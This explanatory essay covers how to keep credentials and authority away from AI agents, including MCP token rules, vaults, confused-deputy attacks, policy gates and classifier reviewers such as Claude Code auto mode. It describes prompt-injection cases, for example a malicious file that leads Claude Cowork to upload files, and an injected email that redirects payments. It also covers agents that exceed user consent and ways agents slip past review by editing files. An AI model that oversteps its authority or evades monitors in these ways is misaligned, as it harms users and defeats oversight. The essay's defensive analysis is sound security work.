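A broker often consists of several programs in a row, and a carelessly built link between them can return a powerful token to the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, has a rule against this. An MCP client, on the agent's side, sends requests to an MCP server, which offers the tools. MCP's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. The project lists the version of July 28, 2026 as current.

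Suppose the company puts an MCP server between the payments agent and the bank. In the simplest design, the server forwards whatever token the agent presents. That token has to be valid at the bank, so the agent holds a bank token again and is no longer separated from the credential.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) rules this out by tying each token to its audience, the service meant to accept it. The client must name its target when it requests a token. The server must reject any token not issued for it, and must not pass on the token it received. To call the bank, the server uses a separate token issued by the bank's authorization server.

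Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. The MCP server may limit how many requests a client makes or check what they contain, and a client with a token that works at the bank can avoid both by calling the bank directly. Forwarding also makes requests harder to trace, because the bank's log may attribute a request to the wrong party and the MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one of them can use the token at the others. Even a server that only relays requests today may need its own checks later, which are easier to add if the tokens are separate from the start.

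The rule doesn't specify how the server should get its own token on the user's behalf. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that companies currently improvise this step, and mentions an open request for MCP to support token exchange explicitly. RFC 8693 would fit well, since one of its intended uses is to let a server exchange the token it received for a narrower one to use with downstream services.

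The July 2026 version also removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is now independent. A server that needs to keep data between requests, such as a half-finished batch of payments, gives the client an identifier, called a handle, to send back with the next request. The Model Context Protocol guidance forbids servers from accepting a handle as proof of identity, because an attacker might guess or steal one. The server has to verify every request, much as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires.

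Another change puts the name of the requested tool in a header. A gateway in front of the server can then block "create payment" for an agent that should only read balances, without reading the request body. It can't evaluate the payment itself, because the amount and account are still in the body.

### Anthropic's Managed Agents

*Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that Anthropic had to rebuild because its first design kept credentials too close to the agent. The service, Managed Agents, dates from April 2026 and runs long tasks for customers on Anthropic's infrastructure. Each agent has a harness that calls Claude, a sandbox where Claude runs code and edits files, and a session, which is an append-only log of every event.

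In the first version, all of these shared one container. This made file editing fast and saved the engineers from designing connections between services, but if the container failed, the session was lost. When a container froze, an engineer had to open a command line inside it to find the cause. Because the container often held user data, the team could hardly debug it in practice.

The security flaw was that the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. A prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment", as in the unsafe payments agent. An attacker who got the tokens could then start new sessions without the original restrictions and assign them work.

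One possible fix was to keep the tokens in the container but narrow their scopes. Anthropic's engineers considered this insufficient because it relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and models keep getting more capable. An earlier assumption about Claude's limits had already become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it approached its context limit, so the engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became useless. An outdated assumption about a token would be more serious because it could create a security hole without anyone noticing.

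For example, an agent's token that can only create draft payments can still move money if the bank automatically releases drafts under €50. The person who chose that scope may think someone has to release every draft and not know about the bank's setting, but a capable model with time to experiment could discover it.

This is a good argument against relying on narrow scopes alone, but not against using them. A proxy attaches the token with whatever scopes it has, so the same model could find the same €50 loophole through the proxy. The proxy prevents an attacker from taking the token elsewhere and exploiting the loophole without any checks or records.

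Anthropic's solution was to move the harness out of the container. The harness now uses the sandbox like any other tool, by sending it a name and an input and getting text back. The session log is also separate, so if a sandbox fails, the harness can report the failure to Claude and start another. (Responses also begin sooner, because Claude no longer has to wait for a container before it starts.)

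Two patterns keep credentials out of the sandbox. For Git, the service configures the connection with the repository's token at set-up. For other tools, it stores OAuth tokens in a vault, and Claude's MCP calls go through a dedicated proxy. The proxy receives a token associated with the session, uses it to fetch the right credentials from the vault and calls the outside service. The harness never receives the credentials either, so neither the reasoning component nor its sandbox holds the vault's secrets. The placeholder method for command-line tools came later.

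According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the vault uses envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the credential and a second key encrypts the first, so a copy of the stored data is useless without the second key. Retrieving a credential also requires a signed request token.

*How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an outside review by hi120ki, concludes that code in the sandbox can't access credentials and that the design therefore eliminates token theft by prompt injection. This conclusion holds for the two original patterns if they work as Anthropic describes. It is too strong for the later placeholder method, because a program that uses a stored secret to fetch another token brings that token into the sandbox. Anthropic's account explains the design but doesn't report any attempts to break it.

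### Sixteen probes of a working vault

Kenney and colleagues tested a vault in operation, although it was their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault. On September 27, 2026, they ran two experiments inside the product's sandbox, where an agent's code would run. In one, the code had a connector to FRED, an economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and in the other, to GitHub, where developers store code.

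The evaluation used 16 probes, each with a secure result defined beforehand. Five probes tested whether the vault attached the credential only for the declared address. Ten more covered five other areas, with two probes for each: environment variables, files, leaks to other sites, the code's view of its own requests, and access to the cloud provider's credentials. The last probe tested whether a permitted call worked.

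The permitted call was the positive control, a test that should succeed if the system works. The code requested the current user's details from GitHub without supplying a credential. GitHub returned an authenticated identity, so something outside the code must have added the credential.

The negative controls were calls that should not receive a credential. The code contacted three echo services, websites that send back whatever they receive, and none returned the credential. It also called OpenAI's API, which replied that authentication was missing. Both positive and negative controls are necessary, because a sandbox with no network connection would pass every test for leaks.

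The searches inside the sandbox found nothing either. None of its 20 environment variables looked like a secret, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. Requests to the internal addresses where cloud machines can obtain credentials timed out after six seconds. All 16 probes had the expected result.

The FRED connector, however, didn't work. FRED requires its key in the web address, but the connector was set up to put it in a header, so FRED rejected the call. No credential leaked, and the researchers scored security separately from whether a connector worked, so the failure didn't affect the perfect security score. It does weaken the FRED half of the evidence. Because no call to FRED succeeded, there is no proof that the vault was attaching a usable credential, and the absence of a leak could mean only that there was no credential to leak.

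Sixteen probes are too few to estimate how often a vault fails, and the researchers describe their study as a functional check rather than a certification. They didn't test some likely attack routes. For example, a permitted site can redirect a request to another address, and a badly built broker might send the credential there too. They also didn't test what happens if an attacker controls the permitted site itself. Because the probes were fixed, they don't show how well the vault would withstand a capable model actively looking for a way around it.

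Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding a vault. They calculated each score by multiplying the threat's likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Without a vault | With a vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to another site | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
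| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The scores are judgments, so a drop from 16 to 8 doesn't mean the risk halves. The experiments directly support only two of the large drops, those for credentials sent to another site and credentials found in the running environment.

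The score drops most for secrets pasted into a prompt, and that drop depends mainly on people. A vault can't stop an employee from pasting a bank token into a chat, although it removes the usual reason to. Kenney and colleagues recommend that companies also detect and block pasted credentials. The low score seems plausible only for a company that does so or trains its staff well.

Indirect prompt injection still scores 12 because the broker attaches the token to a fraudulent payment request just as it would for a real invoice, unless something else stops the request first.

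## Why an agent without secrets can still misuse its access

A hijacked payments agent can ask the broker to pay an attacker's account even after the company has moved its bank token into a vault. Custody means holding a secret, while authority means being able to cause an effect, with or without the secret. A vault removes the reasoning component's custody but leaves its authority unchanged. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, therefore lists two separate threats. In token theft, an attacker copies a credential and uses it from somewhere else. In the second threat, called the confused deputy, "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The confused deputy problem is much older than LLMs.

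### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

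A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system opened it and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy found no easy fix. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. Banning output to that directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. A list of forbidden files would have needed updating whenever somebody added a sensitive file.

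The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own extra permission, and couldn't specify which one it was using. It could therefore write a file if either source allowed it. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and other things besides files needed protection.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. Knowing the billing file's name would then be useless to a customer without permission to write to it. The compiler would have its own capability for the statistics file and would use it only for statistics.

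The payments agent could work similarly. The accounts system would issue a reference to each approved invoice, with the payee and amount already fixed, and the agent would pass that reference to the broker without supplying an account number. A false account number in an email would then have no effect on the payment. *SUDP* (2026) proposes a related protocol in which the holder of a secret uses it only within limits the user has signed for that operation.

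### How a broker becomes a confused deputy

Most brokers accept ordinary arguments, such as an account number, and this recreates Hardy's problem:

1. The company lets the broker use the bank token for any payment, because it has many suppliers.
2. A stranger's email persuades the agent to request a payment to a new account.
3. The broker makes its usual checks of the session token, the connector and the bank's address. All three are in order, so it attaches the bank token and sends the request.
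4. The bank checks the token and makes the payment. It has no way of knowing that the account number came from a stranger.

The broker used its own authority to pay an account number that a stranger supplied, just as the Tymshare compiler used its own permission to write to a file that a customer named. Every check passed because none of them covered who should receive the money.

The problem is harder to trace when several agents work together. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks one agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. The agent reads a message that requests a payment and passes the request to a finance agent without including that the user authorized only reading. The finance agent's tool then makes the payment with a valid credential.

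Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* that a proxy concentrates an agent's authority rather than removing it. If several agents share one credential behind the proxy, the logs can't show which agent made a call.

Common tools for building agents leave it to developers to check whether each call an agent makes should be allowed. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of two popular frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can call, but by default none compared the values in each call with a policy before running it. They may check that an account number has the right format, but not whether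 the company should pay that account. In a demonstration with mocked payments, LangChain's default set-up changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. Developers can add their own check, so the audit doesn't show how many working products have this flaw.

### Leaving through an approved address

An agent can also misuse a network permission without using its owner's credentials. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and the user's credentials stay outside it. A proxy restricted network traffic to a list of approved addresses, including Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work.

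An outside report showed how an attacker could exploit this. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. A vault for the user's credentials couldn't have prevented this, because the attacker had supplied the credential.

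Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now recommends treating each entry as permission to use every function at that address. If the payments agent's sandbox allows the bank's API so that the agent can check balances, it also allows every other operation that a usable credential permits, and that credential might belong to somebody else.

Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy has to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request. The fix prevents uploads to an attacker's account, but it doesn't limit what a hijacked agent can do with the machine's token.

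Logs are little help with this kind of misuse. Anthropic notes that when a malicious tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log records only a successful, authorized call.

### The intersection rule

Hardy's compiler could write a file if either the user or the compiler had permission. A safer rule requires both. Under the arrangement that Thakker recommends, an agent working for one person has its own identity, and each request also carries that person's identity. The agent can do only what both of them may do. A further restriction to what the task requires gives this rule:

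**effective authority = what the agent may do ∩ what the user may do ∩ what the task needs**

The symbol ∩ means "intersection", the set of actions that all three allow.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as a failure to apply the user's limits. In its example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everybody's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, and it answers the employee. Customer-service agents make similar errors in tests. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that checks each tool call against rules, and 268 of the calls it stopped involved something the customer didn't own.

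Suppose Alice in accounts asks the payments agent to pay one invoice. The company has 400 suppliers on record, and Alice handles 60 of them.

| | Permitted actions | Permitted recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read invoices, create payments | 400 recorded suppliers | Up to €10,000 each |
| Alice | Read invoices, create payments, view payroll | Her 60 suppliers | Up to €5,000 each |
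| Task | Read one invoice and pay it once | The supplier on that invoice | €4,200 |
| **Effective authority** | **Read one invoice and pay it once** | **That supplier's recorded account** | **€4,200** |

Alice can't use the agent to pay a supplier she doesn't handle, and the agent can't use her access to view payroll. The agent can't pay the attacker's account because it isn't on the supplier record. If the invoice came from a supplier outside Alice's 60, her permissions and the agent's wouldn't overlap for that payment, so it should fail.

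The rule shouldn't apply to everything the broker does. The broker has to write to the audit log, which Alice must not be able to edit, so requiring her permission would stop it from keeping records. Hardy's compiler likewise had to write to a statistics file that its users couldn't edit. The broker should use a separate authority to write its own records, and it should not let the agent supply a file name or any other destination for them.

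Some agents also have no requesting user. If the payments agent runs every night and pays whatever is due, Alice's row no longer applies. Thakker recommends giving an agent that does a job for the business its own identity, with permissions restricted to that job. Without Alice's limits, those in the other two rows have to be stricter.

The last limit is the hardest to set, because a company can look up what Alice and the agent are allowed to do, but it can't look up what "pay this week's invoices" requires.

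### Limits at the provider and in each call

The bank is often the best place to set a limit, because the limit then applies even if the broker fails. The company can use one identity that only reads balances and another that only creates payments. Anthropic points out that an agent with read-only database access is suitable for far wider use than one that can change the data. Thakker would also separate permission to propose a change to computing infrastructure from permission to apply it.

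Provider-side scopes are usually broad, however. A scope may allow payments without restricting who receives them, so the broker or a policy gate also has to check the arguments of each call. Mellafe Zuvic built a gate called ScopeGate that does this in a fixed order:

1. The tool must be on a list.
2. Restricted arguments, such as the recipient's account, must have approved values.
3. The amount must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
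4. The request must have an idempotency key, a unique reference that helps prevent the same payment from running twice.

ScopeGate refuses anything that fails a check or causes an error. Like the supplier record, the list of approved accounts must be out of the model's reach.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that adapted its attacks to the reasons for each refusal. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls. These were small tests by one independent researcher, with mocked payments. An earlier version of ScopeGate had accepted "not a number" as an amount because that value doesn't count as greater than the ceiling, which shows that even a simple limit can have a bug.

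### Progent and limits for each task

Fixed lists can't express what a particular task needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a policy for each task and ordinary code to enforce it. A policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. One rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is "alice". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

The model writes a policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one didn't. If it would, the change requires approval; otherwise, Progent applies it automatically. An email with injected instructions may cause the model to propose a looser policy, but Progent won't apply it without approval.

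Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These tests automatically approved every request for a looser policy, to represent a careless user. Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5% on its own. Only 6% of updates needed approval, and when a person reviewed the initial policy and those updates, no attacks succeeded.

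*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could lead Progent to loosen its own restrictions. The solver addresses this well only if whoever approves the changes is careful. The paper also points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. The solver can't ensure this, because it compares a new policy with the old one without checking whether the old one was right.

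In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) later tested Progent on banking tasks, using a smaller open model, Gemma 4 26B, as both the agent and the policy writer. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. All 16 successful attacks occurred in tasks where the user hadn't named the recipient's account, such as "pay the bill, like last month". The model couldn't get the right account from the request, so its policy didn't restrict the recipient and allowed the attacker's account.

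Yu and colleagues take their rules from the company's written policy instead of the user's request. Their gate, NOMOS, allows payments only to recipients whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history. No money reached the attacker's account in 288 combinations of task and attack, and the agent completed 70.8% of legitimate tasks. But the gate refused one legitimate payment because the recipient's account appeared only in the bill. In eight of the 288 cases, the agent sent an injected payment that the user hadn't requested, which the policy permitted because the recipient was already in the history.

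Yu and colleagues work for a company and tested their own system against a competitor. They used only 16 banking tasks, so the difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. Their explanation for Progent's failures is more convincing than the exact percentages. Both approaches have trouble with many invoices, because a new supplier's account often appears only on the invoice. Somebody has to add the account to the supplier record before the agent can safely pay the supplier.

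Ji and colleagues mostly restrict how information moves between tools, because an attacker may control a tool call's arguments. Their system, SEAgent, labels each tool by properties such as whether it reads outside material and how much harm it could do, and tracks information as it passes through the agents and tools. One rule blocks moderately or highly sensitive actions that follow from reading unfiltered outside material. Another prevents an untrusted agent from using a trusted one to reach a sensitive tool. Ji and colleagues tested this second rule only in a case study, in which a web-browsing agent told a smart-lock agent to open a door.

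SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero. It wrongly blocked few legitimate tasks, but that result comes from a different benchmark. For the payments agent, the rule about outside material would be too strict, since every payment follows from reading a supplier's email. The company could have SEAgent ask a person to review the payment instead of blocking it. Another weakness is that SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, whereas Progent blocks it.

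### Harm from permitted steps

Limits on individual calls can't prevent every kind of misuse. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within what the task needs, such as persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. A series of calls can also do harm even if each one is permitted. For example, a dishonest supplier on the company's records could submit 20 false invoices for €9,000 each, all below the €10,000 limit. A monthly limit on total payments to each supplier is the obvious remedy, but it requires the gate to keep a record of earlier payments.

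An agent can also leak data gradually. Thakker suggests that companies rehearse an attack in which a hijacked support agent sends out customer records in its normal replies, a few at a time over a week. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an experiment in which harmless-looking tool calls combined into harmful sequences with a success rate above 90%.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that closely resembles that of the payments agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. An injected instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but several steps earlier the agent put more into the file than the totals the user wanted sent.

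One proposed remedy is to record lineage, meaning which files and data each new file came from. If the agent reads invoice rows and then writes a report, the system treats the report as possibly containing them. Before the agent sends the report, a monitor compares its lineage with the user's instruction. If the lineage is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" and the system blocks the action. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and for one agent it reduced harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a more general method, in which rules can refer to all the messages, tool results and approvals that led to an action.

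*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a live agent and found that in 22 of 60 runs it combined permitted steps in a way that exceeded the user's consent. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that tracked the actions' combined effect eliminated the problem.

They also identify violations that can't be detected from the record of a single run. Suppose a scheduling assistant may tell other people when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. One day the user is busy with an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers 2 p.m. On another day the user has the same free times but is busy with a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers 4 p.m. Both times are free on both days, so each answer is acceptable on its own. But if the assistant offered a different time because of the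 interview, its choice reveals something about why the user is busy.

The policy requires two runs with the same request and the same authorized information to disclose the same thing. A single run can't violate it, because a violation is a difference between two runs. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't catch any violation, however capable it is. A monitor could instead block every message sent after the assistant reads private information, but it would also block many legitimate messages.

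None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares separate runs. Detecting leaks that way would still be difficult, because LLM agents can answer the same request differently by chance. A monitor would need many runs to distinguish a leak from this randomness, and its evidence would still be only statistical.

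## Who reviews an action: fixed rules, models and people

A payment can pass every check on its token, recipient and amount even if nobody asked for it, so a reviewer has to judge the payment itself before the money moves. A policy gate can enforce any rule that can be written in advance as a list or a limit. A model reviewer can assess whether an action fits what the user wanted, which fixed rules can't fully specify. A human reviewer can phone the supplier and answer for the decision afterwards, but will soon stop reading the requests if fifty arrive every day.

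### What a policy gate can settle

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a case that suits a policy gate well. Browser agents worked on pages containing requests to approve access not named in their task. In one case, the task named an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the request on the page was for Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the page's version in all five runs. The gate had the account name from the task, so it refused every time. A gate that checked only which program was requesting access would have let the requests through. Across the experiment, the unauthorized action succeeded in every attack run without a defense and in none with the gate, and every legitimate run finished.

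Rules do much worse when the text of an action doesn't determine its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the standard command, "make clean && make". What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it deletes temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code and the project's history. A rule that checks only the command text can't distinguish the two cases.

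Payments are easier to check because the request contains the account and the amount, which mean the same thing every time. But a gate can't be used to decide whether "pay this week's invoices" covers an invoice that is due next Monday.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97% by August. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic contrasts it with the response to whole plans, which users reject 39% of the time. This may mean users review plans more carefully, although they may also reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

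Users also turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. OpenAI's staff did much the same with Codex, the company's coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority allowed every command that began with "python". They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks switched off.

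Sometimes people can't properly review an action because the approval prompt doesn't show them the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists complaints from Claude Code users, including a notification that left out the command awaiting approval and a dialog that scrolled past the explanation.

To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

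These testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing of their own to lose, so an accountant approving real payments would presumably do better, though how much better is unknown. The decline over a session is more likely to carry over, since an accountant who approves payments all afternoon faces the same monotony.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic introduced it as an option in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is now the default for Claude Code's terminal sessions.

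Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers:

1. **Actions that run because a rule allows them.** A fixed list covers tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. Users can add narrow rules of their own. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
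2. **Edits inside the project folder.** These also run without review, on the grounds that a developer can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps a history of every file.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file operations outside the project all go to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a quick filter gives a single yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and this second review makes the decision. This saves compute because only flagged actions get the slower review.

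Both stages use a long written policy. One part, the same for every customer, explains how to determine what an action does and what the user has authorized. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge the contents of the script. The user's words count as permission only for what they name, and anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized. A request to "clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorize the agent to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not permission. Customers can edit the rest of the policy, which lists the systems they trust, the kinds of action to block and the exceptions. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the agent is working in and has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, disabling logs or searching for usable credentials.

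When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running unattended.

### Why the classifier doesn't read everything

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes all the agent's explanations and the tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages.

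Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving an action. An agent trying to delete something might write that the user had implicitly agreed earlier, and the classifier might accept that claim. Anthropic also removes tool results, because they can contain an attacker's text. If text on a web page leads the agent to try to send a file of passwords to a stranger, the classifier doesn't see the page. It sees a request to send passwords to an address the user didn't mention, which is enough reason to refuse.

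When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real overeager actions, perhaps because the longer text gave the agent's own account more influence. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect with a reviewer that received a report of what each command had done. It let 7.8% of dangerous tasks end in harm when it also read the whole conversation, but only 1.0% when it read just the command and the report.

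Removing tool results leaves the classifier with no record of where a value came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent cancels "job abc123" when the user never gave that number. The agent may have looked it up or made it up, and the classifier can't distinguish the two cases. The same problem applies to account numbers in the payments agent. Suppose the user writes "pay this week's invoices" and the agent asks to send €4,200 to a certain account. The request is identical whether the account number came from a fraudulent email or from the supplier record.

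The isolation is also incomplete, because the agent writes its tool calls after reading the attacker's text. A payment's reference field, for example, could contain a sentence aimed at the reviewer. Anthropic therefore adds a probe that scans tool results before they reach the agent and attaches a warning if they look like a hijacking attempt. An attacker has to get past the probe, hijack the agent, and then make it produce an action that the classifier accepts as both safe and wanted.

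Since March, Anthropic has restored the classifier's access to selected facts. It can now check whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends code there, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts describe the agent's environment without including text written by strangers.

### Codex Auto-review and Chrome's User Alignment Critic

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex runs in a sandbox, where most of its actions need no approval. With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent reviews requests that would otherwise go to the user, for example, to reach a blocked website or edit a file outside the permitted folders.

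Trębacz and colleagues report a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer handled the other 720, approving 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody. Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer from the main agent because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which puts pressure on it to treat an approval as another obstacle.

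Auto-review gives its reviewer more to read than auto mode does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this includes the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. This helps with the account number, because the reviewer might read the supplier's email and notice that the new number came from there. But if the reviewer reads the email, whoever wrote it can address the reviewer as well as the agent.

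Google took the opposite approach with its User Alignment Critic, which reviews an agent's actions in the Chrome browser. According to Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, the Critic receives only metadata describing a proposed action, without the unfiltered web content behind it. It vetoes the action if this description doesn't match the user's goal. Parker accepts that the Critic has less context but argues that its job is simpler, since it only has to approve or reject.

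| Reviewer | Actions it reviews | What it reads | What it doesn't read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | All except those a rule allows and edits inside the project | User's messages, tool calls, a few facts about the repository | Agent's explanations, tool results |
| Codex Auto-review | Requests that would otherwise need the user's approval | User's messages, agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and results | Agent's hidden reasoning |
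| User Alignment Critic | Each action proposed in the browser | User's goal, metadata about the action | Unfiltered web content |

Parker promises only that web content can't poison the Critic directly, and gives no error rates. A purchase from the wrong seller could still have metadata that matches the user's goal. Google Cloud therefore overstated the protection when it later claimed that the Critic instantly vetoes the action if an injection tries to hijack the agent.

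### How often the reviewers are wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, used to measure how often the classifier blocks harmless work. The second contained 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

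| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower review can only overrule a block, so it reduces false alarms but lets more bad actions through. That is probably worthwhile for a coding agent that runs thousands of commands. A company that pays 400 invoices a month might prefer the quick filter alone. At the rate in the table, the filter would hold about 34 legitimate payments a month for someone to check, but it would miss far fewer bad ones.

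The 17% miss rate is the most important result for overeager agents, but it is based on only 52 cases, of which about nine were missed. The 95% confidence interval is therefore wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overeager action that an employee approved and nobody flagged later.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the shared history. Changes to the instructions haven't fixed this without doing more harm than good. With payments, a classifier could similarly take a manager's "yes, settle up with them" as approval for an invoice the manager has never seen.

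OpenAI's figures look better, but they come from invented cases. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It caught 99.3% of injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.2% when the test also included attempts to delete or alter data. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses were actions the reviewer rated too minor to block, and that they often agreed with that rating. The two products can't be ranked from these figures because each company wrote its own test.

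In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode by giving Claude Code 128 requests that made the goal clear but left open how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. The researchers say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% because the workload was different, which is fair, since they chose the requests to be ambiguous. The number of actions that were never reviewed is more worrying. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. When the usual command for a job wasn't available, the agents often got the same effect by editing the underlying file. If the company kept its supplier record as a file in the agent's project folder, the agent could change an account number there without review.

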